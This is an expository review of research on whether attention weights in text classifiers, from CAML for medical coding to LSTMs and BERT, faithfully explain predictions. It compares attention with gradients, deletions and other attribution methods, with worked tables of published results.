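In FastText, each word has a fixed score w·e for each class, and the prediction depends on the average of these scores, so a person can read them like the weights of any other linear classifier. Wang and colleagues' network has 32 sets of attention weights and was 0.3 to 2.2 points more accurate than FastText on seven large datasets.

### Separate weights for each diagnosis code

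Attention seems to add much more when a text has many labels. Hospitals mark each stay with codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), a standard list of diagnoses and procedures. A single discharge summary may need sixteen codes, and the evidence for each can be in a different place. Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, therefore gave every code its own attention weights. Their network, CAML, first computes a vector hₙ for each position from about ten adjacent words. Each code ℓ has a query u_ℓ, a weight vector β_ℓ and a constant b_ℓ, and the network computes

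a_ℓ,ₙ = exp(u_ℓ·hₙ) / Σₘ exp(u_ℓ·hₘ)

v_ℓ = Σₙ a_ℓ,ₙ hₙ

p_ℓ = σ(β_ℓ·v_ℓ + b_ℓ)

The code for pneumonia can then draw on a chest X-ray report while the code for heart failure draws on an ultrasound result.

Mullenbach and colleagues trained CAML on 47,724 discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, a public set of intensive-care records from one hospital. They compared it with logistic regression on word counts and with a convolutional network (CNN) without attention. The CNN takes the highest value that each vector component reaches anywhere in the text and uses the resulting vector to predict every code. In the table, precision at 8 is the share of the eight highest-scoring codes that are correct.

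| Classifier | Micro-F1, 8,922 codes | Macro-F1, 8,922 codes | Precision at 8 | Micro-F1, 50 commonest codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 27.2 | 1.1 | 54.2 | 53.3 |
| CNN | 41.9 | 4.2 | 58.1 | 62.5 |
| CAML | 53.9 | 8.8 | 70.9 | 61.4 |

On the full list of 8,922 codes, CAML's micro-F1 is 12 points higher than the CNN's, probably because the CNN has to fit the evidence for every code into a single vector. With only 50 codes, the CNN is slightly ahead of CAML, although a variant of CAML that also uses the codes' written descriptions reached 63.3. Mullenbach and colleagues had tuned CAML for the full list and expected better settings to improve its results on the shorter one. Tuning also gave the two networks different numbers and widths of filters, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attention.

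The logistic regression trails the CNN by only four points in precision at 8, a ranking measure, but by almost 15 points in micro-F1. Adjusting the cut-off for each code, as Lin and colleagues did for legal texts, might have recovered part of the difference. It would not have helped much with rare codes. Averaged across codes, the logistic regression's AUC was 0.56, barely better than chance, while CAML's was 0.90.

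To test the explanations, Mullenbach and colleagues showed a physician four snippets for each of 100 predicted codes, without saying which method had chosen each one. Each snippet contained the four words its method ranked highest and five words on either side. The physician marked every snippet that adequately explained the code.

| Source of the snippet | Informative | Highly informative |
|---|---|---|
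| CAML's attention weights | 46 | 22 |
| Similarity to the code's description | 48 | 20 |
| Logistic regression weights | 41 | 18 |
| CNN | 36 | 13 |

The test used only one physician and 100 codes, so CAML's small lead over logistic regression could easily be due to chance. For an aneurysm code, the two methods chose the same passage. The snippets in the second row came from a search for words that resemble the code's official description, with no classifier involved. They did about as well as CAML's, although the search had an advantage because the test excluded the roughly 12% of cases where the search found nothing. So a snippet can convince a physician without being related to how a classifier reached its prediction.

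*Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2021) weakened this result further. It could not exactly reproduce CAML's outputs. It also re-scored the physician's ratings, which came without a record of which method had produced each snippet, and the numbers changed substantially. In the ranking, CAML swapped places with the description search, and logistic regression swapped places with the CNN.

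CAML's successors kept the separate weights for each code and improved the rest of the network. *PLM-ICD* (2022) reports a micro-F1 of 57.5 for LAAT, a recurrent network from 2020, and 59.8 for PLM-ICD, which uses a pretrained transformer. Macro-F1 rose only from 8.8 for CAML to 10.4 for PLM-ICD. *Code Like Humans* (2025), which still treats PLM-ICD as the state of the art, cites a replication study in which the F1 for a code rose with the number of training examples up to about 100 and then levelled off. Rare codes therefore seem to need more examples, or knowledge from elsewhere, rather than a better way of weighting words. PLM-ICD is hard to reproduce. *Can GPT-3.5 Generate and Code Discharge Summaries?* (2024) obtained notably lower scores than the published ones and left PLM-ICD out of its comparison. It noted reports that PLM-ICD's training depends on the random seed.

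Models have become more accurate, but the text they highlight is still not convincing evidence for their predictions. *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (2025) compared the text that CAML, LAAT and PLM-ICD highlight with evidence marked by people. All three had an F1 below 9% under each of four ways of counting matches, and LAAT scored higher than the more accurate PLM-ICD in three of the four. Rationales from the language model Gemini 2 Flash reached 21.6%. The networks scored low partly because they highlighted too much text. In one of the counts, they highlighted between 65,000 and 92,000 pieces, while people had marked about 2,270, so a stricter threshold might have improved their scores.

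The codes are also incomplete. Searle, Ibrahim and Dobson (2020) found in *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard* that the most frequent codes in MIMIC-III are missing from up to 35% of the cases where they belong. Some predictions counted as errors are therefore probably correct.

### A linear SVM, an attention LSTM and BERT on the same texts

Lai, Cai and Tan (2019), in *Many Faces of Feature Importance*, trained a linear SVM, an LSTM with attention and BERT, among other classifiers, on 12,000 Yelp reviews, film review sentences from SST, and hotel reviews, some genuine and some invented by paid writers. The last column of the table gives the attention LSTM's accuracy gain over the SVM as a share of BERT's gain over the SVM. For Yelp, this is (93.9 − 92.3)/(95.5 − 92.3) = 1.6/3.2 = 50%.

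| Dataset | Linear SVM | LSTM with attention | BERT | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 92.3 | 93.9 | 95.5 | 50% |
| SST | 80.8 | 82.6 | 92.2 | 16% |
| Hotel reviews | 86.3 | 88.4 | 90.9 | 46% |

The shares differ mainly because BERT's lead over the SVM varies. The LSTM beats the SVM by about two points on every dataset, while BERT's lead ranges from 3.2 points on Yelp to 11.4 on SST, whose texts are single sentences. The hotel result is the least certain because the test set has only a few hundred reviews, so a two-point difference amounts to a handful of reviews.

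These results don't show how much attention contributed to the two-point lead, because Lai and colleagues did not train an LSTM without attention. Word order and word vectors could explain the whole lead. Lai and colleagues were mainly interested in which words are important to each classifier, and a plain LSTM has no generally accepted built-in measure of that.

For the SVM, Lai and colleagues measured a word's importance by the size of its weight, and for the two networks by its average attention weight. They then compared the top k words from two classifiers with the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of words on both lists divided by the number on either. One Yelp review praises a burrito restaurant for being "simple and relatively quick". The ten top words for each classifier were:

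- SVM: sauce, seating, park, prepared, even, always, can, fresh, quick, favorite
- LSTM: me, be, relatively, enough, always, fresh, ingredients, prepared, quick, favorite
- BERT: a full stop, ingredients, relatively, quick, places, enough, dinner, typically, me, i

The SVM and the LSTM share five words out of fifteen, a similarity of 0.33. The SVM and BERT share only "quick", a similarity of 0.05.

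Across the datasets, the SVM's top words resembled those of XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, more than those of either network. On SST, the top one or two words from XGBoost and the LSTM overlapped less than random choices would. Two classifiers did not reliably share more words when they predicted the same label, and they usually shared fewer in longer texts.

The low overlap does not show which list is right. A favourable review often contains many favourable words, and classifiers can reach the same label from different ones. Some of the disagreement also comes from how importance is measured, since the lists became more similar when Lai and colleagues used LIME for all the classifiers. Still, replacing an SVM with an attention LSTM to gain two points of accuracy will probably produce quite different highlights, even on texts where the label stays the same.

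### Replacing learned weights with equal ones

*Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) compares an LSTM trained with attention to the same LSTM trained with every attention weight fixed at 1/n, where n is the number of words. Two of the datasets use MIMIC-III summaries, one to predict diabetes and the other to tell chronic from acute anaemia. The table gives F1 for the positive class.

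| Dataset | Average words | Learned weights | Equal weights | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 1,858 | 77.5 | 70.6 | 6.9 |
| Anaemia | 2,188 | 93.8 | 89.9 | 3.9 |
| IMDb | 179 | 90.2 | 87.9 | 2.3 |
| SST | 19 | 83.1 | 82.2 | 0.9 |
| 20 Newsgroups (hockey or baseball) | 115 | 94.2 | 93.4 | 0.8 |
| AG News (world or business) | 36 | 96.4 | 96.0 | 0.4 |

Learned weights matter most for the hospital records. Under equal weighting, a single mention of diabetes in a 1,858-word summary gets a weight of about 0.0005, so the other words can outweigh it. Each word in a 19-word sentence gets about 0.05. Length is not the only factor, since attention adds little for the newsgroup posts, which are also fairly long. Their subject probably shows in many words, so an average still reflects it. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the two news datasets from their later tests, reasoning that weights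 a network doesn't need cannot explain its predictions.

A second experiment shows that the learned weights still carry useful information. Wiegreffe and Pinter replaced the LSTM with a small network that processes each word separately and combined its outputs using fixed weights. With equal weights, the network's F1 was 40.4 on diabetes and 86.3 on IMDb. With weights copied from the trained attention LSTM, it reached 75.3 and 90.5, compared with 77.5 and 90.2 for the attention LSTM itself.

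This model is close to a readable classifier because its output is a weighted sum of scores for single words, and context affects only the weights. But a person could not work out those weights without the LSTM, so the way the model sets them is still opaque.

*Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2019) separates two experiments that are easy to confuse. The first trains the network with equal attention weights from the start, which shows how much accuracy attention adds. The second trains with attention and switches to equal weights only for testing, which shows how much the trained network relies on the attention weights it learned. The table gives accuracy for a recurrent network with a single attention layer.

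| Dataset | Learned weights | Equal from the start | Equal only in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 83.4 | 82.4 | 82.6 |
| IMDb | 90.7 | 89.9 | 84.4 |
| AG News | 96.4 | 96.3 | 95.7 |
| Yelp | 66.7 | 66.2 | 60.4 |

A network trained with equal weights loses at most one point, because its other parts can adjust to averaging. A network trained with attention can't adjust if its weights are made equal only after training, and it loses about six points on IMDb and Yelp. Looking only at the last column would therefore lead a reader to greatly overestimate what attention contributes.

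Vashishth and colleagues repeated the test with HAN. Using equal attention weights from the start of training changed its accuracy by −1.0, +0.2, +0.1 and −0.7 points on the four datasets, which are smaller changes than Yang and colleagues found. On all four datasets, HAN was also slightly less accurate than the network with a single attention layer.

Results were very different for tasks with two texts. On SNLI, a three-class entailment dataset, equal weights lowered accuracy from 75.7% to 33.9%. Vashishth and colleagues conclude that attention is crucial for such tasks, but the drop is this large because of how they built the network. The second sentence affects only the attention weights, and the final layer receives only the weighted sum of the first sentence's vectors. Fixing the weights therefore removes the second sentence entirely, and accuracy falls to about the level of guessing.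 A network that also passed the second sentence to the final layer by another route would probably lose less accuracy.

The experiments on ordinary text classification agree closely. Both teams found that learned attention weights add about one point on SST. In the comparison by Lai and colleagues, BERT led the linear SVM there by more than eleven points, so most of the accuracy gap on such sentences must come from something else, and the benchmark results suggest pretraining. The main exceptions are long documents with scattered evidence and tasks with thousands of labels.

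### Pooling layers and self-attention

All these experiments replace an attention layer on top of a recurrent network. The recurrent network has already added context to the word vectors before this layer combines them, so an average can preserve much of what matters. In a transformer, the self-attention layers themselves add context to each vector. Without them, the vector for "dull" in "never dull" would contain no information about "never".

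Vashishth and colleagues tested this by shuffling the attention weights inside a trained BERT, one layer after another. Accuracy fell substantially, even on single-text classification, where shuffling had reduced the accuracy of recurrent networks much less. Like the other changes made after training, this shows how much the trained network depends on its attention weights, but not how accurate a transformer would be if it had learned to combine words in some other way.

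Self-attention is therefore essential to BERT's accuracy, while a pooling layer is not essential to an LSTM's. Self-attention is also much harder to display. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, point out that the debate about attention as explanation has mostly concerned LSTM classifiers with a single attention mechanism, which gives one weight per word. Most of BERT's 144 sets of weights describe how one word's vector draws on another's, not how a word affects the label.

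A list of word weights from BERT depends on which sets of attention weights one uses. Lai and colleagues averaged the twelve sets in the last layer for the position whose vector goes to the classifier. They also tried other layers and the maximum instead of the average, and these choices changed how closely BERT's important words matched the SVM's. With the average, the important "words" in the burrito review included a full stop. The accuracy of the whole network doesn't show whether one of these lists deserves more trust than another.

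### Attention combined with linguistic features

Some researchers add hand-crafted features to attention, hoping to make the network more accurate and the attention weights more meaningful. Yang, Mukherjee and Gragut (2017), in *Satirical News Detection and Analysis using Attention Mechanism and Linguistic Features*, did this at the paragraph level, because satirical articles often contain some paragraphs that could come from real news. Their network computes a vector p for each paragraph and a second vector f from its readability, parts of speech, punctuation and psychological word categories. The paragraph's attention score is q·tanh(Wp + Uf + b), so the features influence how much the paragraph counts. Features of the whole article go directly to the final layer.

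The dataset has about 16,000 satirical and 169,000 true articles, and the satire in the test set comes from websites that don't appear in the training set. The table gives F1 for satire.

| Classifier | F1 |
|---|---|
| SVM, words and characters | 87.3 |
| SVM, words, characters and linguistic features | 88.9 |
| SVM, with features from an earlier satire study added | 89.8 |
| HAN | 88.5 |
| Paragraph attention, no linguistic features | 91.2 |
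| Paragraph attention, paragraph features | 91.4 |
| Paragraph attention, document features | 90.1 |
| Paragraph attention, both | 91.5 |

Linguistic features added 1.6 points to the SVM but only 0.3 to the network, perhaps because the network already captures most of what they measure. Both SVMs with linguistic features beat HAN, and the better one scored within two points of the best network. Adding attention over single words to the network lowered its score by about two points. Yang, Mukherjee and Gragut did not test their network with equal paragraph weights, so it is unclear how much of its lead comes from attention.

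The features helped Yang, Mukherjee and Gragut describe satire, but not explain the network's individual decisions. Satirical articles contain fewer capital letters than true ones overall, but their three highest-weighted paragraphs contain more, averaging 7.4 per paragraph compared with 5.8 in true news. Those paragraphs also tend to be longer. In the network, each feature passes through several layers before it affects the prediction, so the researchers could only estimate a feature's importance from the average size of its first connections. That average does not show whether the feature makes an article look satirical or true.

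Li, Wu and Zheng (2020), in *Text Classification with Lexicon from Pre-Attention Mechanism*, moved attention to the start of the network to produce a word list. The network multiplies each word vector e by a weight σ(v·e + b) before it processes any context. A word therefore has the same weight in every text, and a person can sort the whole vocabulary by weight. Li and colleagues added this step to a CNN and to an LSTM that already had attention on top.

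| Network | IMDb | Movie Review | Subjective or objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 89.0 | 79.9 | 92.5 |
| CNN with word weights | 90.5 | 82.3 | 93.7 |
| Attention LSTM | 86.5 | 79.1 | 90.3 |
| Attention LSTM with word weights | 88.3 | 80.0 | 92.1 |

The word weights added 0.9 to 2.4 points. On IMDb they added 1.5 and 1.8 points, between the 0.8 and 2.3 points that pooling attention added there in the two experiments with equal weights. Part of the gain may have come from Li and colleagues' decision to keep the pretrained word vectors fixed, which left the weights as the only way to adapt those vectors to the task. Training the vectors themselves might have brought a similar gain. The models were also not very accurate before the weights were added, since a published TF-IDF SVM that Li and colleagues list reached 88.45% on IMDb, slightly more than both attention LSTMs.

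The word lists were fairly stable. When Li and colleagues took the top 10% of the vocabulary from each of the two networks, the lists shared 64% of their words on IMDb and 56% on the subjectivity data, compared with 10% for random lists. The lists were much more stable than the highlights that Lai and colleagues compared, but they contain less information. "Terrible" and "amazing" both rank high because the weights have no sign, and "dull" has the same weight in "never dull" as in "always dull". The later layers, which remain opaque, determine how a word affects the label.

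## Tests of whether attention weights give the reasons for a prediction

A word with a high attention weight may not be a main reason for the label, though a reader who sees it shaded dark will probably take it for one. A three-word text is enough to show how this mistake can happen.

In an LSTM with one attention layer, each word contributes its attention weight aᵢ times its value w·hᵢ to the score, leaving out the constant. Suppose a score above zero means "positive" and the network computes these numbers:

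| Word | Attention weight | Value | Contribution | Score without this word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| Second | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.40 | −0.04 |
| Third | 0.1 | −1.0 | −0.10 | 0.52 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.37 | |

The first word gets 70% of the attention but contributes least to the score. Most of the positive score comes from the second word, which gets 20%. The last column shows the score after removing a word and rescaling the other weights to sum to 1. Removing the first word raises the score, because its value of 0.1 was pulling the average down. Only removing the second word changes the label.

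If z is the total score, removing word i lowers it by aᵢ(w·hᵢ − z)/(1 − aᵢ). A larger attention weight aᵢ makes the change larger, but whether the score falls or rises depends on whether the word's value, w·hᵢ, is above or below z.

Shading words by their contributions would solve this part of the problem, but it would still credit positions rather than words, because the vector at each position also reflects neighbouring words. In "never dull", for example, the vector for "dull" also reflects "never". Researchers cannot look up why a trained LSTM made a prediction, so they have tested whether attention weights have the properties a faithful explanation should have.

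### Agreement with gradients and deletions

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained bidirectional LSTMs with an attention layer on seven two-class datasets, as well as on question answering and entailment. For each text, they compared the ranking of words by attention with rankings by two other measures. The first was the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a word's input changed slightly. The second was leave-one-out, which measures how much the prediction changes when a word is deleted.

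They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings have a τ of 1, and unrelated ones about 0. The table gives averages for one predicted class in each dataset, and the averages for the other class differ by at most 0.09. The last column is for a network that processes each word separately, so a word's vector contains no information about the words around it.

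| Dataset | LSTM: attention and gradients | LSTM: attention and leave-one-out | No context: attention and gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| IMDb | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.66 |
| AG News | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Diabetes | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Anaemia | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.81 |

A τ of 0.38 means that the two rankings agree on 69% of word pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement is much higher when each word's vector is computed without context, because the word's attention weight then multiplies its gradient directly. In an LSTM, changing one word alters the vectors at many positions, so the word's gradient depends on many attention weights besides its own.

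A weakness of Kendall's τ here is that it counts every pair of words equally. Suppose two methods agree perfectly on the top two words of a 20-word sentence and order the other 18 at random. They are sure to agree on only the 37 of the 190 pairs that involve a top word, so τ would average about 0.19, yet the two heat maps would look alike to a reader. Jain and Wallace concede that unimportant words may add noise, but reply that this noise should also reduce the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out. That agreement was, on average, more than 0.2 higher than either method's agreement with attention.

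### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace also changed the attention weights of trained networks while keeping the vectors hᵢ fixed. One film review ends by calling the film a waste of time. The network gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive, and the word "waste" had a high weight. They shuffled the weights among the words 100 times, and the median change in the probability was 0.006.

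Jain and Wallace then searched for weights as different as possible from the original ones that changed the predicted probability by no more than 0.01. For this review, the new weights emphasised "was" instead of "waste". They found very different weights for many texts in every dataset. The main exception was hospital records that the network labelled as diabetic, probably because a few words in those records decide the label. Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the prediction, so highlighting either one is misleading.

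Such alternatives are easy to find because many different sets of weights give the same score. In the three-word example, weights of 0, 0.457 and 0.543 also give a score of 0.37, although the first word has no weight. Equal weights give 0.367. For a text of n words, the new weights must sum to 1 and keep the score the same. These two conditions leave n − 2 independent ways to change the weights, or 177 for an IMDb review of average length. A confident prediction allows even more alternatives. A probability of 0.01 corresponds to a score of −4.6, but any score below −3.9 would stay within the permitted margin.

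The vectors in an LSTM make it even easier to change the attention weights without changing the prediction. If w·hᵢ were the same at every position, all possible weights would give exactly the same score. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the debate, describes later work that found LSTM vectors to be very similar across positions and identified this as the reason attention fails to explain predictions. This finding led to several attempts to fix the problem.

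### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter found the comparison with gradients and leave-one-out convincing, but not the experiments with altered weights. The part of the network that computes attention weights is trained together with the rest. Jain and Wallace replaced its output with new weights chosen separately for each text, so they did not show that any trained model would produce those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter wanted a single network that learns its own attention and predicts the same labels across the whole dataset while attending to different words.

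They also rejected the idea that an explanation must be the only one. If a review contains five damning phrases, a heat map that highlights two of them and one that highlights two others can both be right. Jain and Wallace had raised this possibility, but thought a model should then highlight all the plausible reasons.

Their third objection was that nobody had measured how much attention weights vary from one training run to another. They trained eight copies of the network from different random starting points. On SST, the copies had similar attention weights. For records that the network labelled as not diabetic, the weights differed a great deal between copies, so the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found there are less remarkable. A record without diabetes may contain no particular evidence on which the weights would concentrate.

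Wiegreffe and Pinter then tried to build the network they had asked for. They trained a second LSTM to minimise, for each text,

loss = difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention weights

where both differences are from the original network and λ sets how strongly training pushes the attention weights away. The table shows alternatives that kept a high F1. The distance between the two sets of weights can range from 0 to 0.69.

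| Dataset | F1, original | F1, alternative | Average change in probability | Distance between weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 77.5 | 77.5 | 0.015 | 0.41 |
| Anaemia | 93.8 | 94.2 | 0.017 | 0.48 |
| IMDb | 90.2 | 90.6 | 0.014 | 0.41 |
| SST | 83.1 | 82.3 | 0.036 | 0.51 |

Training can therefore produce alternative attention weights, and on this point Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply supports Jain and Wallace. On IMDb, the distance from the original weights could reach 0.62 with an F1 of 90.5. On the diabetes data, changing the weights hurt performance more, and F1 fell to 69.0 at a distance of 0.65. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that this should worry anyone who wants attention to give a single true explanation, but they also found that searching for alternative weights separately for each text had greatly exaggerated how freely the weights can vary.

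Their defence of attention relies on another test. A small network that processes each word separately did better with attention weights copied from the original LSTM than with equal weights. They also gave this network weights from alternative LSTMs that differed more from the original than those in the table above. The results are F1 scores.

| Dataset | Equal weights | Original weights | Alternative weights |
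|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 40.4 | 75.3 | 50.3 |
| Anaemia | 87.3 | 93.1 | 93.2 |
| IMDb | 86.3 | 90.5 | 70.0 |
| SST | 81.2 | 82.4 | 59.2 |

On both sets of film reviews, the alternative weights were worse than equal weights. Ordinary training therefore leads attention to words that are informative about the label. But the LSTM may not have relied on those words, so this is only indirect evidence of faithfulness.

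The trained alternatives are also weaker evidence against attention than they seem, because each is a different network from the original. Two networks can reach the same labels through different computations, and each network's attention weights could be faithful to its own computation. Bibal and colleagues report that Jacovi and Goldberg trace the dispute to unstated assumptions about whether similar outputs imply similar reasoning. Either way, attention weights can mislead in practice, since training can produce a network that keeps its accuracy but puts little attention weight on the words it uses.

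### Erasing vectors in order of weight

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, examined one trained network at a time and held attention to a lower standard. They tested only whether the weights rank the vectors by their effect on the output, not how the vectors relate to the original words. As in the last column of the opening table, they set a weight to zero, rescaled the rest and ran the final layer again. They used Yahoo questions with ten topics and three sets of reviews with five or ten possible ratings. Some of their networks were HANs, where they tested the weights on sentences, and others had a single attention layer over all the words.

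Removing the vector with the highest weight almost always changed the output more than removing a random one. In the few exceptions, the two weights were usually close. This is the best evidence that attention weights give the reasons for a prediction. However, the two removals often changed the output by almost the same amount, even when the weights differed by 0.4. In the HANs with recurrent encoders, between 84% and 90% of texts kept their label whether the sentence with the highest weight or a random one was removed. Redundancy explains some of this, since a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences.

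Serrano and Smith therefore removed vectors one at a time, from the highest attention weight down, until the label changed. They repeated this with vectors ranked by gradient, which here measures how strongly the predicted class's probability responds to each attention weight. In the three-word example, changing the label takes two removals in attention order but one in gradient order, which starts with the second word.

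Sixteen of Serrano and Smith's networks had an encoder that adds context. In ten of these, ranking by gradient gave a smaller set than ranking by attention for more than half of the test texts. In all sixteen, gradients gave the smaller set at least 1.6 times as often as attention did. Ranking by attention still usually beat a random order. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention predicts importance only noisily.

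This test doesn't assume that gradients rank the vectors correctly. If removing three vectors changes the label, but removing them in order of attention takes twenty, then the attention order did not give the most compact explanation. The comparison does favor gradients, because they concern the predicted class by definition, while high attention weights might also mark words that support another class, as Serrano and Smith acknowledge.

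In the recurrent networks with attention over all the words, the label often didn't change until nearly all the words were removed, regardless of the order of removal. An explanation that needs hundreds of words is of little use to a reader, even if it is faithful.

### Whether a high weight means support

Attention weights have no sign, so a high weight can belong to a word that counts against the prediction. In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) measured how often this happens. They removed or masked the highest-weighted word in each text and checked whether the probability of the predicted class rose. If it did, the word had counted against the prediction, and they recorded a violation. The opening example is a violation because removing its first word raises the score.

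They compared attention weights alone with attention weights multiplied by their gradients. For a linear output, the gradient of the score with respect to aᵢ is w·hᵢ, so the product equals the contribution in the opening table. They also tried only the size of the gradient or only its sign. The text classifiers were LSTMs and convolutional networks, and the last column is for questions about images.

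| Importance score | Yelp | AG News | Image questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Attention × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| Attention × size of gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Attention × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |

In the third row, the size of the gradient reduces violations on AG News from 28% to 7%, although it adds no information about direction. Much of the problem on that dataset is therefore that attention picks out words with little effect on the prediction, and the missing sign is only part of it.

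A violation may not always be an error. The test assumes that a high weight means the word supports the prediction, but a defender of attention could say that shading only marks words that mattered. Many readers will not make that distinction. One Yelp review in the study contains the phrases "good service" and "horrible garbage". The network predicted a negative rating, but attention gave both phrases weights of the same sign.

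### Which method should attention agree with?

Jain and Wallace based half of their case on attention's low agreement with gradients, though they said they didn't regard gradients as ground truth. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) asked whether established explanation methods agree with each other. They trained DistilBERT and an LSTM with attention on five datasets, then ranked the words of 500 test texts from each dataset using methods that included LIME, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. Integrated gradients averages gradients along a path from an empty input to the real text, and DeepLIFT compares the network's internal values on the text with those on a reference input. The table gives Kendall's τ for the two sets of film reviews.

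| Methods compared | LSTM, IMDb | LSTM, SST | DistilBERT, IMDb | DistilBERT, SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and LIME | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Attention and integrated gradients | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Attention and DeepLIFT | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| LIME and integrated gradients | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| LIME and DeepLIFT | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

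On DistilBERT, hardly any of the explanation methods agree with each other, so a low rank correlation (τ) between attention and another method isn't evidence against attention in particular. Neely and colleagues argue that researchers should stop judging attention by rank correlation. They doubt that one ideal ranking exists, and they show a sentence for which most methods highlight the same word although the average τ is only 0.01.

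Their LSTM results support Jain and Wallace more than this conclusion suggests. On film reviews, the LSTM's other explanation methods largely agree with each other but not with attention. The agreement between LIME and integrated gradients is especially informative because LIME doesn't use gradients. On pairs of sentences, however, the explanations agree much less, even for the LSTM.

Agreement between explanation methods also depends on their settings. *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, used LIME with 250 altered copies of each text instead of 1,000. The τ between LIME and integrated gradients on the LSTM was 0.25 on IMDb and 0.62 on SST, compared with 0.65 and 0.50 in the later version. This measure varies too much to settle small differences between explanations.

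Neely and colleagues recommend trying several explanation methods and having people check whether the results match their intuition for the task. This would test plausibility, but a plausible heat map may still misrepresent the model.

Bastings and Filippova question the debate itself, asking why researchers would use attention to find the words that mattered most when other methods exist for that purpose. Gradients account for the whole computation from the word to the output, while attention weights describe only one step in the middle. Computing gradients takes one line of code and one extra pass through the network. Bibal and colleagues answer that the network learns attention anyway to improve its predictions, so it would be convenient if the same weights also explained them. That is a reason to try to improve attention, but it doesn't make the existing weights more faithful.

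The alternatives to attention also have problems. Bastings and Filippova mention that deleting words can produce unnatural text and that some gradient methods give unreliable results. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey these methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that all of them depend on assumptions, such as what it means for a word to be absent. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation was below 0.5. Still, using gradients instead of attention gives a user a score that at least reflects a word's effect on the output, under assumptions the user can state.

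### Mathematical results and transformers

Attention weights in transformers can also change without affecting the output. An attention head computes a new vector for a position as Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ, where each vⱼ has d numbers. Adding changes uⱼ to the weights leaves this vector unchanged if Σⱼ uⱼvⱼ = 0, and the weights still sum to 1 if Σⱼ uⱼ = 0. For a text of n tokens, these conditions give d + 1 equations in n unknowns. In BERT, d is 64, so a text of 512 tokens leaves at least 447 independent ways to change a head's weights without affecting its output. For a sentence of 20 tokens, there may be none.

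Bibal and colleagues describe a proof by Brunner and colleagues (2020) that a transformer's attention weights can be split into a part that affects the output and a part that does not. The first part, called effective attention, is a better candidate for an explanation than the full weights. Using it removes one source of ambiguity, but another remains because the vectors vⱼ still mix information from many words.

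Other analyses in the survey compare attention with Shapley values, the averages on which SHAP is based. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) proved that attention flows, which trace attention through successive layers, are Shapley values, but raw attention weights are not. This proof alone does not show that attention flows explain predictions, because Shapley values can divide up any quantity and explain a prediction only if the prediction is the quantity being divided.

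Attention weights can encode the predicted label. Bai and colleagues (2021) considered the case where every document contains the same meaningless tokens, such as A, B and C. The vector for A may become similar to the vector for "good". The attention layer can then signal "positive" by giving A a high weight, although A occurs in every document and so is not evidence for any label. The heat map would correctly show where the summary vector came from, but not the evidence that led the model to choose "positive".

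The tests on transformers are fewer and harder to compare. Neely and colleagues used attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers to estimate how much information from each word reaches the final vector. Rollout assumes that the layers mix information from different words in proportion to those weights alone, so low agreement with other methods could be due to rollout itself or to attention.

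Liu and colleagues tested transformers only on questions about images. Even attention multiplied by gradients, the best general method on simpler networks, had a violation rate about 14 points higher on these transformers. They suspected that depth was the cause, and when they added layers to their text classifiers, violations increased for almost every method. This suggests that explaining predictions by single words becomes harder in deep networks, whether or not the method uses attention.

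Some transformer heads have a clear role. Bibal and colleagues cite studies in which particular heads in BERT linked verbs to their objects or nouns to their determiners. These findings describe how the network processes language in general, but they do little to explain why one review got its label. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) called the dispute over attention "unlikely to be resolved soon".

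### Where attention weights are a better guide

Attention weights are a more trustworthy explanation when a few words decide the label, as in the records of diabetic patients. Shuffling the weights for these records changed the predictions, and it was hard to find very different weights that gave the same output.

The type of task seems to matter as well, though the evidence is less consistent. Vashishth and colleagues argued that attention can explain predictions about pairs of texts, where networks depend on it much more. In the 2021 study by Neely and colleagues, equal attention weights lowered DistilBERT's accuracy by one or two points on film reviews but by 18 points on an entailment dataset. But a network can need its attention layer even if the weights don't summarize its reasons well. In Jain and Wallace's LSTMs, τ between attention and gradients was about 0.4 on entailment, hardly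 more than on film reviews. Bastings and Filippova add that even in translation, where attention is crucial, gradient-based methods match words with their translations better than attention weights do.

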